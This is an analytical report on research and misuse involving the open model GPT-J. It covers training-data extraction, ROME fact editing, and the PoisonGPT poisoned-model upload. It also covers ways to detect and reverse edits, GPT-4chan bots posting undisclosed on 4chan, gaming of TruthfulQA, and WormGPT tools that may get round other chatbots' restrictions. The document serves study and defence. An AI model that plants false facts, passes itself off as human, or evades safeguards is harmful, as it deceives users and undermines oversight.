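Neither study of GPT-J looked inside the model, so in principle an API that continued any text without filtering could have replaced the weights, but generating enough text would have been expensive. At the $0.002 per 1,000 tokens that OpenAI charged for one of its models in 2023, the 500 billion tokens that Nasr and colleagues generated with GPT-J would have cost $1 million. Even a billion tokens from the OpenAI model would have cost $2,000, and they used a smaller sample to avoid that expense.

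Access to an API could not have replaced the Pile. Without the training text, nobody can count copies, and a failed search does not show that a passage is new. Carlini and colleagues ran into this problem with Meta's OPT, even though they had its weights. The 66-billion-parameter version reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. Without Meta's version of the training text, they could not tell whether Meta's removal of duplicates had worked very well or the text differed so much from the Pile that the test used the wrong passages.

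Nasr and colleagues also used GPT-J to interpret the ChatGPT results. The Good-Turing estimator gave a minimum of 1.5 million memorised sequences for ChatGPT, but they had seen how far it underestimated the number for GPT-J. If ChatGPT's curve had the same shape as GPT-J's, the true figure would be in the hundreds of millions.

### Better controls

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) improved on the GPT-2 control by comparing one model's results on text it had seen and text it could not have seen. The study used OLMo 2, an open-weight model with a public training set, and tested it on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after it. When the model had to continue a passage by 10 tokens, it succeeded with 7.54% of the passages from the training data and about 1.84% of the later ones, so about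 a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, which supports both earlier studies' choice of that length.

The 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* used much shorter matches, of five words, and reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026) objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that such short matches can easily be coincidence, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries that could give away the wording. Cooper published the criticism after people involved in copyright lawsuits asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as evidence.

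### Copyright and privacy

An average such as GPT-J's 1% does not show whether a model has memorised a particular book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, the collection of pirated books in the Pile. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. This probability is the product of the 50 tokens' individual probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, it would be only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability was above 0.1%.

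Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", it generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book. At a threshold of 1%, 91% of the book was extractable from this model and only 0.4% from Pythia 12B. EleutherAI trained both Pythia and GPT-J on the Pile, and GPT-J is half the size of Pythia 12B, so it probably also memorised very little of the book. Anyone with the weights and a copy of the book can check this.

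Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that if a model has memorised a book, the file of weights counts as a copy of the book. If they are right, developers of open-weight models face more legal risk than companies that offer only an API, because every download could be an illegal distribution of the book. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, and a court could order the destruction of the model. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but think the law may have this effect.

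Courts have so far disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes a Munich court's finding that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics and a London court's finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of its training pictures. US courts had not yet decided the question. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, and Cooper expect them to find a copy only where someone can easily extract the work. By that standard, a court would be fairly unlikely to find copies of most books in GPT-J, though it might find copies of short texts that have been heavily duplicated.

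Whether training itself is legal is a separate question. In November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, concluded that EU law generally permits it under an exception for text and data mining (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). The judges have yet to rule and need not follow his advice. The exception covers "lawfully accessible works" (quoted in Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026), so it may not protect training on Books3.

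The privacy risk from GPT-J is small as long as the Pile is available, because an attacker can search the Pile directly. The risk would be greater for a model with public weights and private training data, such as one a company had fine-tuned on customers' emails. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) lists ways to reduce memorisation, including removing duplicates, retraining, and "unlearning", which alters a trained model so that it no longer reproduces certain text. Retraining and unlearning cannot change copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

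## Editing facts inside GPT-J: the ROME study and the PoisonGPT demonstration

The memorisation studies compared GPT-J's output with its training text without examining the model's internals. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find where a model stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and to change the fact by altering the weights there. They worked mainly with the largest GPT-2 and repeated the main experiments on GPT-J.

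### Causal tracing

As a model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown", it produces one vector for each token at each layer. Causal tracing tests which of these vectors matter for the answer, "Seattle". It takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the program runs the model normally and saves every vector.
2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses most of the information about the subject and usually gives a wrong answer.
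3. In the restored run, it repeats the corrupted run but puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The model then carries on from there without further interference.

The effect of that vector is

P("Seattle" in the restored run) − P("Seattle" in the corrupted run)

Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of the vectors that can bring the right answer back.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 completed correctly. On average, the model gave the right answer a probability of 27%, and the noise cut this to 8.5%. Restoring vectors near the end of the sentence could recover the answer, as expected, because the model makes its prediction from the last vector. More surprisingly, so could restoring vectors in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage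 points.

They then restored the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks separately. Restoring a single block's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring the feed-forward outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention outputs raised it by 1.6.

From this they proposed that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant part to the end of the sentence. The maps for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B looked similar, although attention in the first few layers mattered more than it did in GPT-2.

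### How ROME changes a fact

Meng and colleagues tested this explanation by editing facts, with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats the expanded vector inside a feed-forward block, which has 16,384 numbers in GPT-J, as a key, k, that identifies the subject. The compressed vector that leaves the block is the value, v, which holds information about the subject. The matrix W that does the compressing then works like a lookup table:

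Wk = v

To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME needs a key, a new value and a change to W that connects them.

1. **The key, k\*.** The program runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower" after several short random openings and averages the expanded vectors at the last token of the name.
2. **The value, v\*.** It searches for an output vector that makes the model say the tower is in Rome. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower.
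3. **The new matrix, Ŵ.** It adds a correction to W:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The term v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the output the editor wants and the one the layer gives now. C describes how keys usually vary, which the researchers estimated from 100,000 keys in Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by the key shows that the edit works:

Ŵk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*

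Many other matrices would also turn k\* into v\*. This one disturbs the outputs for the layer's other keys as little as possible, measured by the total squared error. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, the output for some other key k changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\* · k) / (k\* · k\*)

A key that has nothing in common with k\* keeps its old value, and one for which the fraction is a tenth gets a tenth of the change. The edit is therefore most likely to alter facts about similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris.

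The correction is a column of 4,096 numbers multiplied by a row of 16,384, so it has rank one. It can change all 67 million weights in W, but only 20,480 numbers determine it. A rank-one LoRA update has the same form, but LoRA learns its numbers by training, while ROME calculates the correction directly once it has k\* and v\*. One edit to GPT-2 took about two seconds on a professional GPU.

After the edit, the model continued "The Eiffel Tower is right across from" with "St. Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy". When the researchers instead fine-tuned the attention weights in a late layer, the model could repeat that the tower was in Rome, but it placed the tower across from the Eiffel Tower. On their project page, Meng and colleagues describe this as the difference between knowing a fact and saying it, and they say that the same edit works in GPT-J.

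### Results on COUNTERFACT

To measure this difference, Meng and colleagues built COUNTERFACT, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. One of them moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The test has three main scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one.
- Generalisation is the same share when the prompt is reworded.
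- Specificity is the share of prompts about related subjects, such as the headquarters of the Turkish Red Crescent, for which the model still prefers the true answer.

These are the results for GPT-J, in per cent:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
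| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Plain fine-tuning taught the model the new statement but ruined most neighbouring facts and damaged the model's writing. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J to state that a musician came from Frankfurt, it wrote that his parents were from "Frankfurt Frankfurt Frankfurt". Limiting how far each weight could move protected neighbouring facts, but then the new fact carried over to fewer than half of the rewordings. ROME did well both at carrying the new fact over to rewordings and at preserving neighbouring facts, with specificity falling by only four points.

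The fine-tuning in this comparison used a single sentence and changed one layer. Training on many rewordings of that sentence and on neighbouring facts would have been a stronger baseline, so the results show ROME's advantage only when an editor has one statement to work from.

ROME could also damage a model in ways that COUNTERFACT's scores did not detect. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Single ROME edits raised GPT-2's perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and a few made the model useless. Two newer models, from Meta and Alibaba, were affected much less. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, later editing methods such as AlphaEdit have largely reduced these side effects.

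### What the edits left unchanged

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports further tests, mostly on GPT-2 and some on GPT-J. An edited model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome when the prompt named the tower. When prompted about famous sights in Rome, it produced text about the Colosseum, and when prompted about Paris, it still placed the tower there. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that their edits worked in only one direction.

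The edits also depended on how the prompt referred to the subject. The post's author edited the model to give English as the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model gave English when the prompt used her name, but French when the prompt described her through one of her films. Another edit changed the model's answer about what cheese is made from, replacing milk with something else. This did not affect answers about "fromage", the French word for cheese, but sometimes affected those about cheddar and other cheeses.

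A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome would draw all these conclusions at once. ROME changes what the model retrieves when it processes a particular name, so the edit carries over to other sentences that contain the name but does not update the related facts.

### The dispute over localisation

Meng and colleagues treated the success of their edits as confirmation of the tracing results. On average, edits to GPT-2 generalised best in the same middle layers where tracing had found the strongest effects. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether this also held for individual facts. If it did, an edit at layer 5 should work better for a fact that tracing locates in layer 5 than for one it locates in layer 17.

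They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editors normally changed, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then edited every fact at each of nine layers and scored the result by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit had achieved:

(P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and this score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

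The last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every other layer tested, which left little variation among those layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got the same result with rewordings, neighbouring facts, other editing methods and another dataset. They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or making the model give the right answer despite a corrupted subject. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

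Hase and colleagues' explanation was that many layers could hold a fact, and that an edit to one can override what the others contribute. This is partly compatible with the ROME paper, which had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, but it undermines tracing a fact to decide where to edit it. They still thought tracing was informative about where a model carries factual information, and credited it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token.

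Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) proposed a mechanism in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. When a feed-forward block in GPT-J compresses its vector, at least 12,288 of the 16,384 dimensions have no effect on the block's output. Some of the information in those dimensions may still distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. A rank-one edit can connect that information to the output, creating a path the model did not use before. The edit then works whether or not the layer held the original fact.

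Later work has mostly supported the doubts about using edits as evidence. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a case where the best possible edits at random places worked as well as adjusting the whole model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a model with a different design. The location of the edit affected the result, but the best matrix to edit was not the one that tracing seemed to indicate.

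In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) defended a different form of localisation. They agreed that tracing was a poor guide, because it relies only on the final answer and tends to pick out the parts that put the answer into words. They looked instead for the layers where information about the subject first appears. For athletes, these were the layers where a simple classifier could first identify a person's sport from the internal vectors.

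They fine-tuned only these layers in three models from Google and Meta. The old facts were then harder to recover, both with multiple-choice questions and by retraining the model on half of the edited facts to see whether the other half came back. Knowing how a model retrieves a fact can therefore help with editing, even though causal tracing is not a good way to choose the layer. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still used tracing to choose layers in a small Google model, but also compared eight ranges of layers by editing 1,000 facts in each.

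### Why an API would not have been enough

Arguments for giving safety researchers model weights often rely on experiments like these. Causal tracing replaces a vector partway through the model's calculation. ROME reads the keys inside one layer, follows gradients back through the later layers to find v\*, and overwrites a matrix. An API allows none of these steps, and even one that offers fine-tuning does not let the customer choose which matrix to change.

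OpenAI's staff could have run the experiments on GPT-3. Outsiders could have made the original discovery with GPT-2 alone, since its weights were public and most of the work used it. Meng and colleagues used GPT-J to show that the method still worked in a model four times as large, and Hase and colleagues used it to test the claim again.

### PoisonGPT

Meng and colleagues had warned that people could use direct editing to add "malicious misinformation, bias, or other adversarial data" to a model. In July 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated such an edit. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe using ROME to make GPT-J answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first person to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which leaves out the "h" in EleutherAI.

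They argued that someone could download such a model by mistake, build a history tutor on it and never notice. They compared the two versions on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. That is weak evidence that the edit was hard to find, because ToxiGen does not cover space travel and a single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit. But a tester would have had to know which fact to ask about, and no benchmark covers every fact.

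Hugging Face disabled the page for breaking its rules on deceptive content. By then people had downloaded the model just over 40 times, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Mithril had put a warning on the page that it did not belong to EleutherAI and was for research only, but had not mentioned the false fact. Mithril had also been in touch with Hugging Face beforehand but had not said it planned the upload.

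The company used its post to announce its product AICert, a tool for proving which data and code had produced a model, and to invite readers to join a waiting list. Vice called the demonstration a "promotional stunt". Hugging Face's head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said the framing served as an advertisement and that the site's existing procedures already limited the reach of such an attack. But she agreed that the origin of models and their data was a serious problem and that tests could miss important behaviour.

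Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, also made more modest claims to the press than in the post, which raised the possibility of poisoned models "shaking entire democracies". Huynh told Vice that this model's consequences were minor, that nobody was likely to have used it in a product, and that most people who downloaded it probably knew about the edit.

The demonstration showed that a small team could plant a false fact in a widely used model with few resources, but not that many people would download the altered copy. The false name worked only on someone who mistyped or misread the real one, and Hugging Face already prevented outsiders from uploading to EleutherAI's own page. Anyone who suspected the copy could also have compared its weights with the original's. A planted fact is harder to detect in a new model, because users have no clean version to compare it with.

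### Detecting and reversing edits

General benchmarks are still a poor way to find a planted fact. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that after ROME inserted misinformation into a model, the model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell only from 62.2 to 61.1. A classifier that also had access to the model's internal vectors could tell edited facts from unedited ones, but this method requires a list of facts to check.

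Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. They made hundreds of edits and trained part of the model to output each new answer from the edited matrix alone. On edits outside the training set, the GPT-J version output the inserted answer 97.6% of the time. Applied to a model like PoisonGPT, the method might produce "Yuri Gagarin" without a prompt about the moon. An investigator would still have to find which question the edit had changed.

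They also found a way to undo edits without the original weights. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, in order of size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A ROME edit is a rank-one matrix and must be large to override the old fact, so it tends to show up in the first few terms. Removing only the first term restored the original answer in 32% of GPT-J edits. Removing two restored it in 73%, and removing 14 restored it in 80% and left the false answer in place in about 2%. The method worked less well on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, where it restored the original answer in at most 63% of edits.

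If removing part of a matrix brings the old answer back, the edit cannot have erased it. Holmov and colleagues reached this conclusion by another method. They looked for a single set of positions in the edited matrix that, when set to zero, would undo many edits. For ROME on GPT-2, zeroing 10% of the weights reversed 82% of edits not used in the search. They concluded that an edit adds a signal so strong that attention in later layers concentrates on it and the original fact no longer reaches the output. The edited GPT-2 gave its new answers an average probability of 87%, compared with 4.5% for the true answers before editing. Such a strong signal would also explain why related facts do not change.

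Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) recovered the original facts from edited models without changing their weights. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, they edited GPT-J and two other models with five newer methods, then trained a prefix of 16 vectors to bring back the original answers. On average, the same prefix recovered about 80% of the facts outside its training set. A prefix made of ordinary text recovered 49%. Finding that text required access to the weights, but anyone could then use it through an API.

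This is useful to auditors looking for planted falsehoods, but it is a problem for developers who want to use editing to remove personal information from a model. If the edit only suppresses the information, someone with the right prompt may be able to recover it.

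## GPT-4chan and WormGPT: GPT-J fine-tuned for abuse and crime

PoisonGPT was GPT-J with one fact changed, but fine-tuning can change how a model writes in general, and two projects used it to adapt GPT-J for abuse or crime. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who explains AI research on YouTube, released GPT-4chan, a version that imitates the users of a notoriously racist message board. A year later a programmer was selling WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that by his account ran on GPT-J.

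### The bots on /pol/

The board is /pol/, short for "politically incorrect", on the anonymous forum 4chan. Its users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages and conspiracy theories, with very little moderation. In 2020 researchers published a collection of these posts so others could study the board. It covers 2016 to 2019 and contains 134.5 million posts, according to *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022), and 3.3 million threads, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022).

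Kilcher's method was ordinary. In *GPT-4chan*, the model card he wrote on Hugging Face as ykilcher, he explains that he trained GPT-J for one pass through the collection, following the model's fine-tuning guide. He then wrote a program that let the model post on /pol/ by itself. Nine bots running at once wrote about 15,000 posts in 24 hours, or one per bot every 52 seconds. Kilcher calculated that this was more than a tenth of all posts on the board that day. Mellor puts the total at 30,000 posts over two 24-hour periods.

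Many users took the bots for people at first. They noticed that somebody apparently in the Seychelles was posting in every thread, and argued about whether this was a government agent, a team or a bot. Mellor reports that empty posts finally revealed the bots. Real users often post a picture without any text, and the model had learned to imitate them, but it could produce only text, so it posted nothing. Users kept accusing one another of being bots even after Kilcher switched the bots off.

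This is weak evidence that GPT-J could have passed for a person elsewhere. Posts on /pol/ are short and often incoherent, so a bot's mistakes do not stand out much. Kilcher had hoped to write a paper that treated the experiment as a kind of Turing test but gave up the idea, according to Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student who analysed the affair in The Gradient (2022).

### Downloads before Hugging Face closed access

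On 3 June Kilcher published a video about the project, along with the model, code for running it on a server and a web page where anyone could try it. He did not release the program that posted to 4chan. By Kurenkov's count, people downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed access.

Kilcher had told Hugging Face about the model in advance. The company was still building a feature to restrict who could download a model, and it rushed out a first version after critics complained. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, initially defended keeping the model on the site because its model card warned readers about it and researchers could learn from it. Soon afterwards the company blocked all downloads. Delangue called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate" and said that Hugging Face would probably have tried to talk Kilcher out of it.

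By then other people had uploaded copies elsewhere. Kilcher denies any connection with them on the model card, but he lists checksums, short codes computed from the original files, so that anyone who finds a copy can tell whether somebody has altered it. Anyone could also still download GPT-J and the collection of posts and repeat the training.

Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, told Vice that OpenAI's restrictions would have prevented Kilcher from doing this with GPT-3, and that he had needed GPT-J to get around them. Cramer found those restrictions annoying in her own work. But when she tried GPT-4chan four times with harmless tweets as prompts, one reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

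### The argument over harm

Kilcher called the project "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He asked his critics for a concrete case of harm from GPT-4chan, or even a likely one that nobody could cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a few lines of pattern-matching code, and complained that they ignored the question. He argued that his bots had not hurt people on /pol/, who read such language every day. He also thought the model was a poor tool for harassment, because it was hard to make it write about a chosen target and because his way of posting would fail on most websites, which require a login, and had got him blocked even on 4chan.

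Critics objected to the bots and to the published model on different grounds. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical-imaging researcher in Adelaide, described the bots' posting as an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part, on a site with many under-age users. This objection does not depend on proof of harm, because research ethics boards require consent in advance. Kilcher replied that he was a YouTuber and not an academic. That explains why no board reviewed the project, but the site's users had still not consented.

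The dispute over the published model concerned its marginal risk, meaning the harm it added to what people could already do. Kurenkov accepted that somebody could build a hate-speech bot from GPT-J or GPT-2, but pointed out that GPT-4chan saved them the fine-tuning, and that Kilcher's code and video would help programmers who knew nothing about AI. The saving was limited, because a person with some experience could repeat the training by following a guide. Anyone who wanted to flood a website also still had to get past its logins and blocks without Kilcher's help.

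His demand for a documented case was less convincing. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was obviously foreseeable, and compared the release to throwing petrol vouchers over a prison wall. Nobody has to wait for the first fire to call that stupid. Anna Rogers, another researcher, argued that hateful text affects mental health cumulatively, like passive smoking. If so, no reader could trace the damage to one bot, and a lack of known victims is what anyone would expect whether or not the bots did harm. The same difficulty applied to the critics, who did not name anyone whom the model had harmed. (Oakden-Rayner received transphobic abuse after the exchange, which Kilcher condemned, but nobody attributed it to GPT-4chan.)

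The model did have a possible use in research. Kilcher's card suggests detecting toxic text by comparing how likely the two models find it:

score = log P(text according to GPT-4chan) − log P(text according to GPT-J)

A high score means the text is much more typical of /pol/ than of the Pile. Kilcher called his first results with this method promising. Kurenkov agreed that the model could help researchers who work on detecting hate speech, but thought Kilcher should have sent it only to those who asked, as he did with the logs of the bots' conversations.

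On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two Stanford professors, published a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. By 5 July 360 people had signed it, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. Liang and Reich accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. They objected to Kilcher posting tens of thousands of hateful messages without disclosing that a bot wrote them. They did not mention GPT-J in the statement or blame EleutherAI for releasing it.

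Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* criticised the statement as unfair, calling the mass condemnation of one independent researcher "unnecessary pitchfork behaviour". Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, was more interested in whether the statement could work. Most signatories belonged to universities and technology companies, where colleagues and ethics boards can enforce a norm. Kilcher had built GPT-4chan outside any such institution, from a free model and free data, and thousands of other people could do the same. The statement could damage his reputation among researchers, but it gave nobody any power over others who downloaded GPT-J. Vee also asked how far responsibility extended to those who had published the tools.

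### Why the TruthfulQA score meant little

Kilcher also said that training on 4chan had made GPT-J more truthful. He based this on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote to test whether models repeat popular errors. GPT-J answered, for example, that the devil would possess someone who drew a pentagram and that people use about 20 per cent of their brains.

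Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods. People often write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so a model that has learned its training text well will repeat the claim, and a better model may repeat it more often. The researchers tried a first batch of questions on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them.

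They counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was a true answer. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. The results, in per cent:

| Model | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 37.9 | 74.5 | 16.2 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 40.0 | 78.9 | 21.9 |
| GPT-J | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

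A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions they tried, and true, informative answers to 87%.

GPT-J scored 17 points lower on truthfulness than a model about one fiftieth of its size. The small model scored higher partly because almost half of its answers contained no useful information. GPT-J gave more answers that were both true and informative than the small model did. But uninformative answers don't explain the whole difference in truthfulness between models, because GPT-Neo 2.7B did better than GPT-J on that combined measure too.

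Lin and colleagues had chosen many of the questions because they were hard for GPT-3, so the larger models might have failed only because of odd wording. To check, they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia in the same form. The larger models did better than the smaller ones on these questions, so the wording was evidently not the main problem. This supports the explanation that the larger models had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

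Kilcher's claim relied on a multiple-choice version of the test with one true option per question. GPT-4chan picked the true option 22.5% of the time, about the same as random guessing (22.6%). GPT-J and GPT-3 had scored slightly lower because they more often picked popular misconceptions included among the options. A model can therefore score higher on this test by losing some of what it learned in training. Kurenkov thought this was the most likely explanation for GPT-4chan's result, and remarked that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have raised its score even further.

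GPT-4chan also scored higher when it wrote its own answers. Kurenkov suspected that many of these answers were irrelevant to the question, and the scoring rules count irrelevant answers as true. A fine-tuned GPT-3 rated the answers automatically, and its training data included nothing that reads like /pol/.

Kilcher told Vice that his results had exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks, which Vee considered a legitimate contribution to research. This interpretation is better than the claim in Kilcher's video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". But Lin and colleagues had already reported that weaker models often scored higher and that no model clearly beat guessing on the multiple-choice questions.

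Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, partly because developers train them to be truthful after pretraining. It introduced a new version with two options per question after *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could score 79.6% on the old version without seeing the questions.

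The new version has a similar fault. *Judging by the cover*, a September 2026 audit, found that a classifier could pick out the true answers with 68.9% accuracy from six features of style, again without seeing the questions. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones, so a model can score above chance just by choosing answers that contradict something.

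### What WormGPT's seller promised and what SlashNext tested

Kilcher offered GPT-4chan for free and explained how he had made it. WormGPT was a commercial product, and most information about it comes from its seller or from companies that sell protection against such tools.

The seller used the name Last on HackForums, a site with a busy market in criminal software. Krebs on Security (2023), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, quotes his advertisement for an alternative to ChatGPT that "lets you do all sorts of illegal stuff". He also advertised unlimited text length and a memory of earlier conversation. He reportedly trained the model on varied data, much of it about malware, but he would not reveal the datasets.

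The security company SlashNext obtained access to WormGPT and described it in July 2023, in a post that Security Boulevard reprinted as *WormGPT* (2023). SlashNext was interested in business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send money. In the one experiment the post describes, the testers asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice, and judged the result "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning".

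SlashNext did not report sending the email to anyone, comparing it with one from ChatGPT or a human scammer, or testing the claims about malware. Two readers who commented on Krebs's article thought the email was an obvious scam, and SlashNext had little better evidence that it was not. The company sells defences against this kind of email, and its post ends by inviting readers to try them.

Some press coverage went further than the post. SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom ‘WormGPT’ for business email compromise attacks* (2023) reported that hackers were using WormGPT to write personalised emails, "significantly increasing the success rate of such attacks", but SlashNext had not measured a success rate. The article also dates WormGPT to 2021, the year EleutherAI released GPT-J.

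### What the seller told Krebs

Krebs traced the seller through old forum accounts to Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer in Portugal. In an interview published on Krebs on Security on 8 August 2023, Morais said that WormGPT had used GPT-J since its launch, that other programmers had done about two thirds of the work, and that roughly 200 customers had paid for the tool. He also said that WormGPT was no different from other uncensored models or from a jailbroken ChatGPT, one that a user has tricked into ignoring its restrictions. He considered the large dataset WormGPT's real advantage.

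Morais gave buyers and journalists different accounts of WormGPT. He told Krebs that he wanted it to help security researchers and that it now blocked subjects such as ransomware, financial crime and murder. In late July he had told a forum user that malware written with it would almost certainly get past most antivirus programs. He had reason to exaggerate the tool's abilities to buyers and to play them down to a journalist who had just found out his name. His remark about the jailbroken ChatGPT is plausible but not an independent measurement.

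His word is also the main evidence that WormGPT ran on GPT-J. If it did, the advertising was misleading. GPT-J can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a service built on it could accept unlimited text only by ignoring most of it. GPT-J had also failed most of the short programming problems in HumanEval, as had even Codex, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on code. A criminal who used GPT-J to write malware would have had to find and correct many mistakes before it worked.

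Sources disagree about the price. Krebs on Security gives €500 to €5,000 for a licence, while Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives tens to hundreds of euros a month. They may be describing different plans, but the difference affects any estimate of revenue. At Krebs's prices, 200 customers would have paid at least €100,000 in total, while at the bottom of Unit 42's range they would have paid a few thousand euros a month.

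The closing date is also uncertain. Unit 42 writes that the developer shut the project down in "mid-2023" because of the bad publicity, but Krebs on Security describes it as still running and adding restrictions on 8 August. Both can be right only if Morais closed it soon after the interview, in which case WormGPT lasted only a short time after SlashNext's post made it famous.

### Later products under the same name

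Around 27 September 2025, after the original WormGPT had ended, somebody began advertising a new product under the same name on the messaging service Telegram and on criminal forums. Unit 42 calls it WormGPT 4, after its Telegram channel, which had 571 subscribers. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for permanent access. Its developers will not say which model they use or whether they have fine-tuned one. They may be passing customers' requests to another company's chatbot in a form that gets around its restrictions.

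Unit 42 also examined KawaiiGPT, a similar tool that first appeared in July 2025 and is free on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its creator claims to have built a custom model and to have more than 500 registered users. However, one of his progress reports mentions work involving Grok and Claude, commercial models from xAI and Anthropic, so the tool may depend at least partly on them.

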